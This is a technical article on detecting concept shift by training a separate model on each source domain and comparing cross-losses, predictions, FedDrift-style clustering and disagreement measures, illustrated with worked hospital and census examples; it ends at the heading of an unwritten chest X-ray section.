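# Detecting concept shift by comparing models trained on different source domains

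## How a familiar input can come to need a different label

Concept shift is a difference in how inputs relate to their correct labels, either between two settings or between two periods in one setting. It matters when people use a statistical model in a different setting or period from the one it was trained in. For example, a bank may score loan applications with a model trained on earlier borrowers, and a hospital may buy a diagnostic model trained on another hospital's patients. The new cases can look just like the old ones but have different correct labels. One way to look for concept shift is to train a separate model on each population that has labelled data, then compare the models' errors and predictions on the same cases.

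### Predictors, losses and domains

A predictor is a function f that takes an input X, such as a patient's test results, and returns a guess at a label Y, such as whether the patient has a disease. A loss function ℓ scores one guess against the true label. The simplest is 0–1 loss, which is 0 for a right guess and 1 for a wrong one. Averaged over a whole population, the loss becomes the predictor's risk, which Lemberger and Panico (2020), in *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*, write as

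R(f) = E[ℓ(Y, f(X))].

Under 0–1 loss the risk is simply the probability of a mistake, and the best possible predictor gives each input its most probable label.

A domain is a population or setting from which such pairs of input and label come: one hospital, one state, one year of loans. Its joint distribution, P(X,Y), is the frequency of every combination of input and label, and it splits into two factors:

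P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X).

The joint distribution of inputs and labels splits into P(X), the distribution of inputs, and P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input. Two patients with identical records can have different diagnoses, so the input does not always determine the label. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, call this stochastic labelling and allow for it because label noise and unrecorded factors are common. The joint distribution also splits into P(Y), the share of each label, and P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs among cases with a given label.

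A source domain is one that supplied labelled training data. The deployment domain is where the predictor is now used, and it has few or no labels.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Suppose hospital A sees 1,000 patients and records only whether each patient's blood marker is high or low. The disease is present in 150 of the 250 patients with a high marker and 50 of the 750 with a low one. The chance of disease is therefore 60% with a high marker and 6.7% with a low one, so the best rule is to call the high group ill and the low group well. That rule is wrong about 150 patients, or 15%.

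Covariate shift is a difference in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. At hospital B, 400 patients in 1,000 have a high marker, but the probability of each label given the marker is the same as at A. The rule's error rate rises to 20% because a larger share of B's patients belong to the group that is hard to classify, but the rule is still the best one for B.

Label shift, or prior probability shift, is a difference in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. At A, 75% of ill patients and 12.5% of healthy ones have a high marker. Hospital C has the same two rates, but only 40 of its 1,000 patients are ill. That gives 30 ill patients and 120 healthy ones with a high marker, so the chance of disease given a high marker is 20%, not 60%. The disease presents just as it did before, and yet the most probable label for a high marker has flipped from ill to well. Lemberger and Panico give the general correction.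 With w(y) for the share of label y in the new domain divided by its share in the old one,

P_new(y|x) = w(y) P_old(y|x) / Σ w(y′) P_old(y′|x),

where the sum runs over all labels y′. For a high marker at C this is 0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 1.2 × 0.4) = 0.2, as the count showed. With two labels, the formula leaves an input's probabilities alone only where the old label was already certain. Label shift thus nearly always changes P(Y|X) as well.

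Concept shift is a difference in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) also differs. Hospital D shows concept shift with no change in P(X). Like A, it has 250 patients with a high marker and 200 ill patients, but only 50 of the ill are in the high group and 150 are in the low group. The marker carries no information about illness at D, and A's rule misclassifies 35% of patients there. This could happen because D diagnoses by a different standard (annotation shift) or measures the marker with a different machine (acquisition shift).

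| Hospital | Difference from A | High marker | Ill | P(ill given high) | P(ill given low) | Error of A's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 25% | 20% | 60% | 6.7% | 15% |
| B | covariate shift | 40% | 28% | 60% | 6.7% | 20% |
| C | label shift | 15% | 4% | 20% | 1.2% | 13% |
| D | concept shift only | 25% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 35% |

The error rate alone is a poor guide to which of these has happened. It rises at B even though the rule is still right there. It falls at C even though the rule gives 150 patients the less probable label, and calling everyone well would give an error rate of only 4%.

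Sources use these terms differently. The standard taxonomy, set out in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* by Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), limits "concept shift", in problems where the input determines the label, to a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) unchanged. Hospital D would meet that definition, but hospital C would not. The wider definition, which covers any change in P(Y|X), is better suited to comparing models, because two models can label an input differently whether or not the mix of inputs has also changed. Under the wider definition, hospital C has both label shift and concept shift. The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) reports "real drift" as the usual name for a change in P(Y|X) and "virtual drift" for a change in P(X), while *Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals* (2025) swaps the two names.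 In a request for public comment on AI-enabled devices, the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, uses "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as names for the same thing.

### An example from census data

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, trained a classifier on 20,000 people in California to predict from nine census variables whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It was right for 81.4% of Californians and 71.8% of people in Puerto Rico. A method that divides such a drop between changes in P(X) and changes in P(Y|X) attributed about nine tenths of it to P(Y|X). P(Y|X) differed most among college-educated people in jobs such as management, business and education. A manager in San Juan with a degree and a forty-hour week could have the same input values as one in San Diego but a different chance of a high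 income.

Liu and colleagues suspected that language contributed to the difference, so they added each person's English proficiency, taken from the census, to the inputs. Accuracy rose to 79.7% in Puerto Rico and hardly changed in California. The relationship between inputs and label had differed largely because the data had lacked a variable that mattered more in Puerto Rico than in California. However, adding the same variable did not significantly improve accuracy when a model trained on California was applied to South Dakota.

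Such cases are common in data of this kind. Liu and colleagues counted 169 pairs of domains in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, and in 87% of them the change in P(Y|X) accounted for over half of the fall. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the project's later version, extended the collection to eight datasets and again found changes in P(Y|X) the most prevalent. These figures do not apply to every field. The 169 pairs include only large falls in accuracy, and the data are tables about incomes, insurance, house moves and traffic. Images are probably different. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) expect changes in P(X) to dominate in images, because people label pictures consistently.

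### Why watching the inputs is not enough

Operators often can't count a model's mistakes right away because true labels arrive late. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, reports delays of 30 to 180 days for payment fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. Yet Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) point out in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* that most published drift detectors need true labels immediately.

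Operators therefore monitor the inputs, which are the data they have. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) groups the usual tools into distance scores between old and new data, statistical tests of whether both come from one distribution, and classifiers meant to distinguish old cases from new ones. A common choice in finance is the population stability index (PSI), which divides a variable into bands and sums (q − p) ln(q/p) over them, where p and q are the old and new shares of cases in each band.

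All of these numbers depend only on the inputs, as do the predictor's scores and confidence levels, since the predictor is a fixed function of X. If P(X) stays the same, their distributions do too, even if P(Y|X) changes. For the blood marker, the PSI relative to hospital A is 0.10 at B, where A's rule is still correct, 0.06 at C, and exactly 0 at D, where the rule fails worst. All three values are below 0.2, a common threshold for an alarm.

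Solozobov ran the same check on 1.37 million loans from the Lending Club dataset. When he changed the relationship between inputs and labels without changing the inputs, all four of his monitors (on features, scores, prediction entropy and confidence) showed exactly zero change in every time window. This result was certain in advance because none of the monitors uses labels, and he presents it as verifying the blind spot rather than discovering it.

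Input monitoring can still catch a concept shift that accompanies a change in the inputs, as at hospital C. According to *Time to Retrain?* (2024), label-free detectors assume that P(X) and P(Y|X) often change at the same time. Where this assumption holds, an alarm is useful, but the operator cannot tell from it which factor changed. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every test for a changed distribution was highly significant but none was operationally meaningful.

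### One model for each source domain

Information about P(Y|X) has to come from labels, and an organisation with several source domains already has labels from each. It can train one source model per domain, using only that domain's data, and give all the models the same inputs. For a patient with a high marker, a good model from hospital A returns a 60% risk and a good model from hospital D returns 20%. Because both models receive the same input, the gap is not due to one hospital seeing more high markers than the other. The comparison can use losses, which need labelled test cases, or the predictions themselves, which need only inputs.

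Liu and colleagues found their managers and teachers by fitting one model to each population and looking for inputs x at which the gap between the two predictions, |f_P(x) − f_Q(x)|, was large. *Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals* applies the idea to successive periods, on the assumption that concept drift will change the function a model learns. Detection requires the reverse inference, from a change in the function to a change in the concept, and this inference can be wrong because two models can differ for other reasons.

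Labelled data from hospitals A and D can show whether these two source domains differ, but a new hospital E, where the models are deployed, may follow A's pattern, D's, or neither. E's unlabelled inputs alone cannot show which. Solozobov lists disagreement between models among the label-free signs of concept drift, but once the models are fixed, their disagreement on E's patients depends only on the inputs, so it cannot settle the question alone either.

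The two questions are easy to confuse because a "target" domain in the literature often comes with labels. Liu and colleagues had 4,000 labelled cases from Puerto Rico and South Dakota after deployment, so Puerto Rico was a second source for the comparison. They say that their method does not work for a target they know nothing about. Answering the question about deployment requires either some labels from the deployment domain or an assumption in their place. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) says that dealing with concept shift must include a later phase of learning, possibly from new labelled examples. The number of examples can be small, since Zeng and colleagues adapted their models with 32.

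The inference from "the models disagree about x" to "the label relationship at x differs between their source domains" then rests on three premises:

- Each source model has learned its own domain's P(Y|X) at x, at least closely enough for the comparison.
- The input x lies in the shared support, meaning that inputs like it occur with reasonable frequency in both domains.
- The gap is larger than chance and the limitations of the models would produce. Chance includes the accidents of which cases happened to enter each training set and of the training run itself.

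A conclusion about the deployed predictor also requires evidence that links the new setting to a known source. This could be a few labels from hospital E, or good reason to believe that E diagnoses, measures and treats its patients the way hospital D does.

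## Comparing losses: how each domain's model does on another domain's data

An organisation that has trained one source model per domain can test every model on every domain's labelled data. Let f_i be the model from domain i, and let L_ij be its average loss on held-out cases from domain j. With K domains, this gives a K × K table. Each diagonal entry L_ii is a model's loss on its own domain, and the other entries are the cross-losses.

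Suppose the models for hospitals A, B and D from the blood-marker example each output the true probability of illness at their own hospital. The table below uses squared loss, (f(x) − y)², where y is 1 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one.

| | Data from A | Data from B | Data from D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model from A | 0.107 | 0.133 | 0.213 |
| Model from B | 0.107 | 0.133 | 0.213 |
| Model from D | 0.160 | 0.208 | 0.160 |

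Comparing a model's cross-loss with its loss on its own domain can mislead. A's model has a higher loss on B than on A only because B has more hard cases. D's model has exactly the same loss on A as on D, although P(Y|X) differs between the two domains.

The better comparison is down a column, between two models on the same cases. The excess cross-loss is

Δ_ij = L_ij − L_jj,

the loss of domain i's model on domain j's data minus the loss of domain j's own model there. A's model has an excess of 0 at B and 0.053 at D. D's model has an excess of 0.053 at A and 0.075 at B. How hard the cases are no longer matters, since both losses come from the same ones.

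### What the excess measures

The excess has an exact meaning if each model has learned its own domain's P(Y|X) perfectly. Write p_i(x) for the probability in domain i that the label is 1 given input x, and take a case from domain j with that input. The expected squared loss of domain i's model is

p_j(1 − p_i)² + (1 − p_j)p_i² = (p_i − p_j)² + p_j(1 − p_j).

The last term is the expected loss of domain j's own model, which no model can avoid. Subtracting it and averaging over domain j's inputs gives

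Δ_ij = E_j[(p_i(X) − p_j(X))²],

the mean squared difference between the two predicted probabilities.

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label that occurred. The same subtraction then leaves, at each input,

KL(p_j ‖ p_i) = Σ p_j(y|x) ln [p_j(y|x) / p_i(y|x)],

where the sum runs over the labels y. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero only when the two are identical, and swapping them generally changes its value. The excess log loss is its average over domain j's inputs.

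Both results are standard in the theory of scoring rules, which are loss functions for probability forecasts. Dawid, Musio and Ventura (2014), in *Minimum Scoring Rule Inference*, state them for a single distribution. Their squared loss sums the errors over all labels, so with two labels it gives twice the figures here; *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) includes a factor of ½ that removes the doubling. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the true distribution achieves the lowest expected loss. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, prove that with such a rule, a model that predicts from an input achieves the lowest expected loss only if it matches P(Y|X) at practically every input that occurs. So with any strictly proper loss, a zero excess between perfect models means that the two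 domains have the same P(Y|X) wherever domain j has data.

The 0–1 loss of a predicted label lacks this property. If each model predicts the most probable label in its own domain, the two have the same loss wherever their labels agree. Where the labels differ, domain i's model has an error rate on domain j's data that is higher by |2p_j(x) − 1|. The excess loss is the average of this difference over all of domain j's inputs, counting it as zero where the labels agree. At hospital D, A's rule differs from the best label only for the high-marker quarter of patients, so the excess is 0.25 × |0.4 − 1| = 0.15. The rule's error rate is 35%, compared with 20% for predicting that every patient is well.

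### Two environments with the same best rule

*Predict then Interpolate* (Bao, Chang and Barzilay, 2021) gives an example that separates these losses. It has two environments, each with binary inputs x1 and x2 and a binary label y. In both, x1 is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and y is a copy of x1 with a 20% chance of being flipped. The input x2 is a copy of y, exact in environment 1 and with a 10% chance of being flipped in environment 2.

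In environment 1 the label always equals x2, so a perfect model ignores x1 and gives the value of x2 a probability of 1. In environment 2 x1 carries some information too. When x1 and x2 agree, the probability that y equals x2 is

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.973,

and when they disagree it is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.692.

Both are above one half, so the best guess in environment 2 is also x2. The two classifiers give the same label for every input, although P(Y|X) differs at every input.

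| Model and loss | Data from environment 1 | Data from environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1, 0–1 loss | 0 | 0.1 |
| Model 2, 0–1 loss | 0 | 0.1 |
| Model 1, squared loss | 0 | 0.1 |
| Model 2, squared loss | 0.0195 | 0.0748 |

The excess 0–1 loss is zero in both directions. Under squared loss, model 1 has an excess of 0.0252 on environment 2, and model 2 has an excess of 0.0195 on environment 1. The identity gives the same numbers: x1 and x2 disagree in 26% of cases in environment 2, so the excess there is

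0.74 × (1 − 0.973)² + 0.26 × (1 − 0.692)² = 0.0252.

The reverse figure is lower only because the two models disagree in just 20% of cases in environment 1. These cases, where the models' probabilities differ by 0.31, account for nearly all of the excess. An average excess of 0.02 can therefore come from a large difference on a minority of inputs.

Bao and colleagues use the example to show how a classifier's mistakes in another environment can reveal which inputs have an unstable relationship with the label, and their algorithm sorts cases by those mistakes. Model 1's error rate rises from zero in environment 1 to 10% in environment 2, but environment 2's own model makes exactly the same errors. The rise therefore comes from x2 being noisier in environment 2, and no other rule would do better there.

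The choice of loss should depend on how people use the predictor. If only the most probable label matters, 0–1 loss is the right measure, and the zero excess here correctly indicates that either model would work. If a clinic treated only patients whose risk was above 80%, the two models would lead to different treatment whenever x2 was 1 and x1 was 0, and the 0–1 comparison would miss this difference. Detecting a difference in the probabilities requires squared or log loss.

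Log loss is more sensitive than squared loss to confident errors. Model 2's excess on environment 1 is 0.095, but model 1's excess on environment 2 is infinite because model 1 gives zero probability to labels that occur there. With real models the excess is usually finite, but a few overconfident predictions can account for most of it. The ranking of two models can also depend on the loss. Waghmare and Ziegel note that strictly proper losses can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data, so it is best to choose the loss before looking at the table.

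Real models are imperfect, and then the squared-loss excess becomes

Δ_ij = E_j[(f_i(X) − p_j(X))²] − E_j[(f_j(X) − p_j(X))²].

Suppose domain j has so little data that its own model is off by 0.2 at every input, while domain i's model is off by 0.1. The excess is 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03. A negative value like this is a sign that domain j's model is poor. It isn't evidence that the two domains share a concept, because part of the error of domain i's model may come from a real difference in P(Y|X). Testing domain j's model on its own training cases makes L_jj too low and the excess too high.

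### FedDrift: grouping clients by cross-loss

In federated learning, many devices or organisations, called clients, train a model together without sharing their raw data. Each client trains on its own data and sends the resulting parameters to a server, which averages them. A single averaged model does badly if the same input needs different labels at different clients. *Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift* (Jothimurugesan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) introduces FedDrift, a method for clients whose data change at different times and in different ways. FedDrift keeps several models, each shared by a cluster of clients, and uses a table of cross-losses to decide which clusters to merge.

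New data reach the clients at every time step. FedDrift starts with one model and a drift threshold δ, and then repeats these steps:

1. Each client computes the loss of every existing model on its new data.
2. The client compares the lowest of these losses with the lowest loss at the previous step. If it has risen by more than δ, no existing model suits the new data, and the client starts a model and a cluster of its own. Otherwise it joins the cluster whose model has the lowest loss.
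3. The server collects L_ij, the loss of cluster i's model on a sample of cluster j's data, for every pair of clusters.
4. The server computes a distance for each pair, d(i,j) = max(L_ij − L_ii, L_ji − L_jj, 0).
5. While the smallest distance is below δ, the server merges the two closest clusters. It pools their data assignments and averages their parameters, giving more weight to the model with more data. The merged cluster's distance to any third cluster is the larger of the two old distances.
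6. The clients in each cluster train their shared model together.

Step 2 uses the best available model so that a client whose data change to a known concept can join the right cluster without starting a new one. The server isolates drifted clients as a precaution, because several may have drifted at once and it does not know whether they moved to the same concept. It retries merges at every step because two new models of one concept may look far apart until they have had enough training.

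Jothimurugesan and colleagues assume that relevant changes in a concept lower a model's accuracy and that each client has enough data for the difference in loss to be statistically significant. They also assume that every client takes part in every round and that every observed drift deserves a response, even if it might be a passing anomaly. They use "concept" to mean the whole joint distribution P(X,Y), so FedDrift is not specifically a test for a change in P(Y|X).

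They tested it on artificial changes with ten clients, ten time steps and 500 cases per client at each step. In MNIST-4, the task is to recognise handwritten digits under four concepts. One keeps the original labels, and the other three swap the labels of 1 and 2, 3 and 4, or 5 and 6. The images stay the same, so this is pure concept shift. The comparison included an oracle that knew in advance which concept each client had at each step. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. For the artificial datasets, it leaves out the moments of drift, when no client could yet have adapted. The number in a dataset's name is the number of concepts.

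| Dataset | FedDrift | Best earlier method | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SINE-2 | 97.43 | 98.49 | 98.45 |
| CIRCLE-2 | 97.82 | 96.04 | 97.84 |
| SEA-2 | 87.29 | 88.04 | 87.76 |
| MNIST-2 | 95.48 | 93.26 | 95.54 |
| SEA-4 | 88.13 | 86.17 | 88.79 |
| MNIST-4 | 93.80 | 82.97 | 94.30 |
| Satellite images | 64.84 | 58.88 | – |

FedDrift's advantage was largest on MNIST-4, where it came within half a percentage point of the oracle, while the best earlier methods reached about 83%. A simpler version of FedDrift, which puts all newly drifted clients into one cluster, reached 90.69%. On MNIST-4, six clients drifted at step 3. Five started new models and one did not detect the change. At step 4 the server merged the three clusters that belonged to one of the new concepts, and after step 5 each concept had exactly one model.

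The results were weaker on SEA, where the concepts are closer together. The label depends on whether x1 + x2 is below a cutoff, and 10% of labels are flipped at random. Two of the four concepts have cutoffs of 9 and 9.5. If x1 and x2 are spread evenly between 0 and 10, these two concepts label only 4.6% of points differently, and the excess 0–1 loss is 3.7 percentage points (0.8 × 4.6). With δ at 0.04, FedDrift would tend to treat them as one concept. But δ cannot be much lower, because an error rate of 10% measured on 500 cases has a standard error of 1.3 points.

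For the table, Jothimurugesan and colleagues chose the best δ for each dataset from values between 0.02 and 0.20. This makes the results look somewhat better than they would in practice, because an operator would not know the best value in advance. In a single trial, however, using 0.04 for every dataset changed FedDrift's accuracy by at most one percentage point.

The satellite data are a more realistic test. The task is to classify buildings and land use in images taken between 2002 and 2017 in five world regions, each of which acts as a client. In Africa, the share of single-unit homes rose sharply in 2014. A model trained on all regions then classified 48% of African images correctly, compared with 66% of images from the other regions. FedDrift switched Africa to a model first created for Oceania for 2014 and 2015, then gave it a separate model for 2016 and 2017. Overall, FedDrift beat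 the best earlier method by 6 points.

Jothimurugesan and colleagues classify this change as label shift, which can change the most probable label for an ambiguous input, as it does at hospital C. The satellite result therefore shows that the method can help with a natural change in the data, but not that it can recognise a change in how people label the same building.

### Which loss to subtract

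FedDrift subtracts L_ii, the model's loss on its own data, from L_ij. The excess cross-loss instead subtracts L_jj, the other domain's best loss. The choice matters when one domain is harder to predict than the other.

Suppose two clinics have the same best diagnostic rule, but clinic 1 records the wrong diagnosis for 5% of patients and clinic 2 for 15%. Both clinics' models learn the same rule. Each has an error rate of 5% on clinic 1's data and 15% on clinic 2's. FedDrift's distance is

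max(0.15 − 0.05, 0.05 − 0.15, 0) = 0.10,

well above a threshold of 0.04, so the clinics stay in separate clusters. The excess 0–1 loss is 0.15 − 0.15 = 0 in one direction and 0.05 − 0.05 = 0 in the other. P(Y|X) does differ here, because the labels are noisier at clinic 2, and the excess squared loss is (0.95 − 0.85)² = 0.01 both ways. But the best prediction is the same for every patient.

Hospitals A and B, which differ only by covariate shift, are a clearer false alarm. The same rule is best for both, but its error rates of 15% and 20% give a distance of 0.05, so FedDrift with a threshold of 0.04 would keep them in separate clusters. Each model would then learn from only part of the relevant data, which is one of the two clustering errors that Jothimurugesan and colleagues set out to avoid.

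A little algebra shows how far the distance can go wrong. Let N = L_jj − L_ii be the difference between the two models' losses at home. Then

L_ij − L_ii = Δ_ij + N and L_ji − L_jj = Δ_ji − N.

The two terms add up to the sum of the two excesses, so the larger term is at least the average excess. FedDrift therefore never merges a pair directly if the average excess is above δ. But a large N can keep two clusters from being merged even if both excesses are zero. This happens to help in the example with x1 and x2, where P(Y|X) does differ and the 0–1 distance is 0.1 although the excess is zero. But the distance would be just as large for two domains that differed only in their mix of easy and hard inputs. Replacing L_ii with L_jj would need no further measurements, because the server already has both.

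Liu and colleagues, who compared models across US states, do use the other domain's best loss, but they divide by it. For a model f_P trained on a source P and tested on a target Q, they define relative regret as

E_Q[ℓ(Y, f_P(X))] / min_f E_Q[ℓ(Y, f(X))] − 1,

where the minimum is over all models of the chosen type. In the notation of the table this is L_ij/L_jj − 1, or the excess divided by L_jj. It is zero for the two clinics and for hospitals A and B. A value of 100% means that the source model has twice the loss that the target's own model would have.

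Dividing the excess loss by the best possible loss changes which shift looks worst. With 0–1 loss, A's rule has an excess of 15 percentage points at hospital D and 9 points at hospital C. But its relative regret is 75% at D and 225% at C, where the best possible error rate is only 4%. The excess gives the number of avoidable errors per patient, which is usually what a hospital needs to know. Relative regret makes easy and hard tasks comparable, but it becomes unstable as the best possible loss approaches zero. For model 2 on environment 1, it is 0/0.

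Liu and colleagues calculated relative regret with 0–1 loss for several datasets often used to compare demographic groups. In the Adult income data, for instance, they trained on white men and tested on non-white women. The regret was small, which they took as a sign that P(Y|X) is largely the same across those groups. The example with x1 and x2 shows why that conclusion is too strong. A small 0–1 regret means that the source model's labels are nearly as accurate on the target data as the target model's, but the probabilities may still differ.

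Another limitation of both the ratio and the difference is that they average over the test domain's inputs, so a large gap at an input that is rare there adds little to either. To find where the label relationship differed, Liu and colleagues first reweighted the cases to inputs that both populations contain.

### Successors in federated learning

Later methods mostly drop the table of cross-losses, partly because filling it in requires every client to receive and test every model. Privacy is another reason. *Client-Conditional Federated Learning via Local Training Data Statistics* (2026) points out that exchanging pairwise losses can disclose information about clients' data, and uses one shared model that adapts to a summary of each client's data. *C2FL* (Domini, Aguzzi and colleagues, 2026) groups moving devices by location, assuming that nearby devices see similar data. *FMCL* (2026) still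 merges the closest clusters step by step, but measures distance between the numerical representations that a large pretrained model gives to each class of data.

Peng and Tang (2025) address the false alarms with *FedDAA*. They argue that methods such as FedDrift mistake a change in P(X) or P(Y) for a change in P(Y|X), and so discard old data that are still useful. FedDAA runs a common model on each client's data and averages its output separately for each true label. The server clusters these averages, and FedDAA reports a change in P(Y|X) if a client's old and new averages fall into different clusters. That client then trains only on its new data, while the others also train on their old data.

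Peng and Tang tested this on images after shifting the labels, rotating the pictures and varying the mix of classes, all at once. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, FedDAA classified 66.0% of images correctly, against 58.2% for FedDrift and 66.6% for an oracle. Its gains over FedDrift on two other image datasets were also about 8 points. Only part of the gain came from telling the kinds of drift apart. Removing the component that does this lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.6 points, while removing the one that chooses the number of clusters lowered it by 9.1.

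FedDAA also defines concept shift more narrowly. It does not report pure label shift, because that leaves the averages for each label unchanged. Peng and Tang justify this by saying that label shift does not affect the decision boundary. This is nearly true for clear photographs, where the image leaves little doubt about the label, but it is false for hospital C, where a comparison of losses would detect the change.

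A newer method, FEROMA, summarizes each client's data in a short statistical profile, with noise added for privacy. The server then sends each client a mixture of the models it holds for similar profiles. In *Federated Learning with Profile Mapping under Distribution Shifts and Drifts*, Li, Fenoglio and colleagues (2026) compared FEROMA with FedDrift and nine other methods on data that changed as often as every round. On MNIST, averaged over four kinds of shift, FEROMA reached 90.7%, ordinary federated averaging 71.8% and FedDrift 57.0%. On two datasets left in their natural state, FEROMA and FedDrift were almost level, with 72.4% against 72.3% for chest X-rays and 42.4% against 42.1% for pictures of everyday objects. The fast artificial changes may therefore explain much of FedDrift's poor result on MNIST. Its computing demands were a clearer drawback, as Li and colleagues could not run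 it with 50 or more clients.

FEROMA's profiles include labels during training, but a new client without labels gets a profile of its inputs only. The server then gives the client the model that matches that profile most closely. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot detect a concept shift in which the inputs stay the same and the labels change. In their tests, a small set of labelled cases from the new client substantially improved the match.

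## Comparing predictions: two models on the same input

Comparing two models' predictions instead of their losses doesn't require labelled test cases. With perfect models, the excess squared loss equals the mean squared gap between the predictions. With real models, the two measures can differ because a gap between predictions doesn't show which model is wrong, or whether both are.

### Labels, probabilities and rankings

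Suppose two models give probabilities f_i(x) and f_j(x) that a patient is ill, and each turns its probability into a label by applying a threshold. Prediction disagreement can then mean several things:

- Label disagreement is the share of inputs to which the models give different labels.
- Probability disagreement is the mean gap E|f_i(X) − f_j(X)|, or the mean squared gap.
- Ranking disagreement is the share of pairs of inputs that the models put in opposite order, so that f_i(x) > f_i(x′) but f_j(x) < f_j(x′). A related measure, Kendall's τ, is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the number of all pairs.

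The table shows these measures for the blood-marker hospitals and for the two environments that share a best rule. Each model outputs the true probabilities for its own domain, and the threshold is one half.

| Models | Inputs from | Different labels | Mean gap in probability | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | hospital A | 0% | 0 | same |
| A and C | hospital A | 25% | 0.14 | same |
| A and D | hospital A | 25% | 0.20 | D's model ranks all patients equally |
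| Environments 1 and 2 | environment 1 | 0% | 0.08 | no pair in opposite order |

Comparing how the models rank patients does not reveal the difference between A and C. With two labels, label shift never changes the order of patients, because the corrected probability always rises with the old one. A stricter diagnostic standard can also leave the order unchanged if it only moves the cutoff, so that fewer patients count as ill. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), a popular measure, is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. It depends only on the ranking, so the models from A and C have the same AUC on any test set.

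Comparing predicted labels doesn't reveal the difference between the two environments, because the two models' probabilities for each patient are on the same side of one half. It can also make a trivial difference look large. If one model gives many patients a 49% risk and the other gives them 51%, the labels differ for all of them.

### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement between labels is hard to interpret when a disease is rare, because two models that call nearly everyone healthy will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

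κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed share of cases on which the models agree, and p_e is the share expected if each model handed out its labels at random, at its own usual rate. Kappa is 1 for full agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Take two models that label 1,000 X-rays as follows:

| | Model 2: disease | Model 2: no disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1: disease | 100 | 160 | 260 |
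| Model 1: no disease | 160 | 580 | 740 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

The two models agree on 680 of the 1,000 X-rays, so the observed agreement p_o is 0.68. The agreement expected by chance is p_e = 0.26² + 0.74² = 0.615, so Cohen's kappa is (0.68 − 0.615) / (1 − 0.615) = 0.17.

Kappa depends on how often the models predict the disease. If each predicted it in half of the X-rays and they still agreed on 68%, kappa would be 0.36. In the extreme case, hospital C's model classifies every patient as healthy. It agrees with A's model on 75% of A's patients, but the agreement expected by chance is also 75%, so kappa is 0 even though the two models rank the patients identically.

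### The NICO++ measure of concept shift

Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *NICO++*, turned label disagreement into a measure of concept shift. NICO++ is a collection of about 232,000 pictures of 80 kinds of object in settings such as grass, water or dim light. Its purpose is to test how well image classifiers cope with unfamiliar settings. Zhang and colleagues assume that each domain has a true labelling function, f_tr for the training domain and f_te for the test domain. With 0–1 loss, they integrate the disagreement of these functions over the inputs of either domain:

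M_tr = ∫ 1[f_tr(x) ≠ f_te(x)] p_tr(x) dx and M_te = ∫ 1[f_tr(x) ≠ f_te(x)] p_te(x) dx.

The term 1[…] is 1 where the two labelling functions differ and 0 where they agree. Each integral is therefore the probability that an input from that domain would get a different label in the other domain. M_min is the smaller integral and M_max is the larger. If each hospital's labelling function returns the most probable label, the functions for A and C differ only on patients with a high marker, who make up 25% of patients at A and 15% at C. M_min is then 0.15 and M_max is 0.25.

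Both numbers appear in bounds on the test loss of any model h:

M_max − S − loss_tr(h) ≤ loss_te(h) ≤ loss_tr(h) + S + M_min.

S measures covariate shift as the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the chosen class, between the pair's disagreement on one domain's inputs and its disagreement on the other's. The bounds hold if the loss is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, and if the class contains both labelling functions. When M_max is well above S, a model that fits the training domain closely must do badly in the test domain.

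Zhang and colleagues also considered the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two joint distributions, which is the sum of a term for P(X) and a term for P(Y|X). The second term is the excess log loss between perfect models. They preferred their own measure because it is easier to estimate from limited data.

The true labelling functions are unknown, so Zhang and colleagues estimated them by training one model on each domain and running both models on both domains. M_min and M_max were 0.15 and 0.19 for NICO++. They were 0.43 and 0.54 for PACS, which mixes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and 0.24 and 0.45 for MNIST-M, which has handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds.

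These figures are poor estimates of concept shift. A coloured background doesn't change which digit an image shows, so the true value for MNIST-M should be close to 0. A model trained on photographs may mislabel a sketch of a dog because it has never seen a sketch, even though "dog" means the same thing in both domains. The estimate then counts covariate shift as concept shift. Ordinary model errors also raise the estimate. Even a model trained on data from the NICO++ test domains mislabelled about 14% of images, so some disagreement is likely without any shift. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless list a value of exactly 0 for identically distributed data, which is true of the labelling functions but not of trained models.

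### The chest X-ray study

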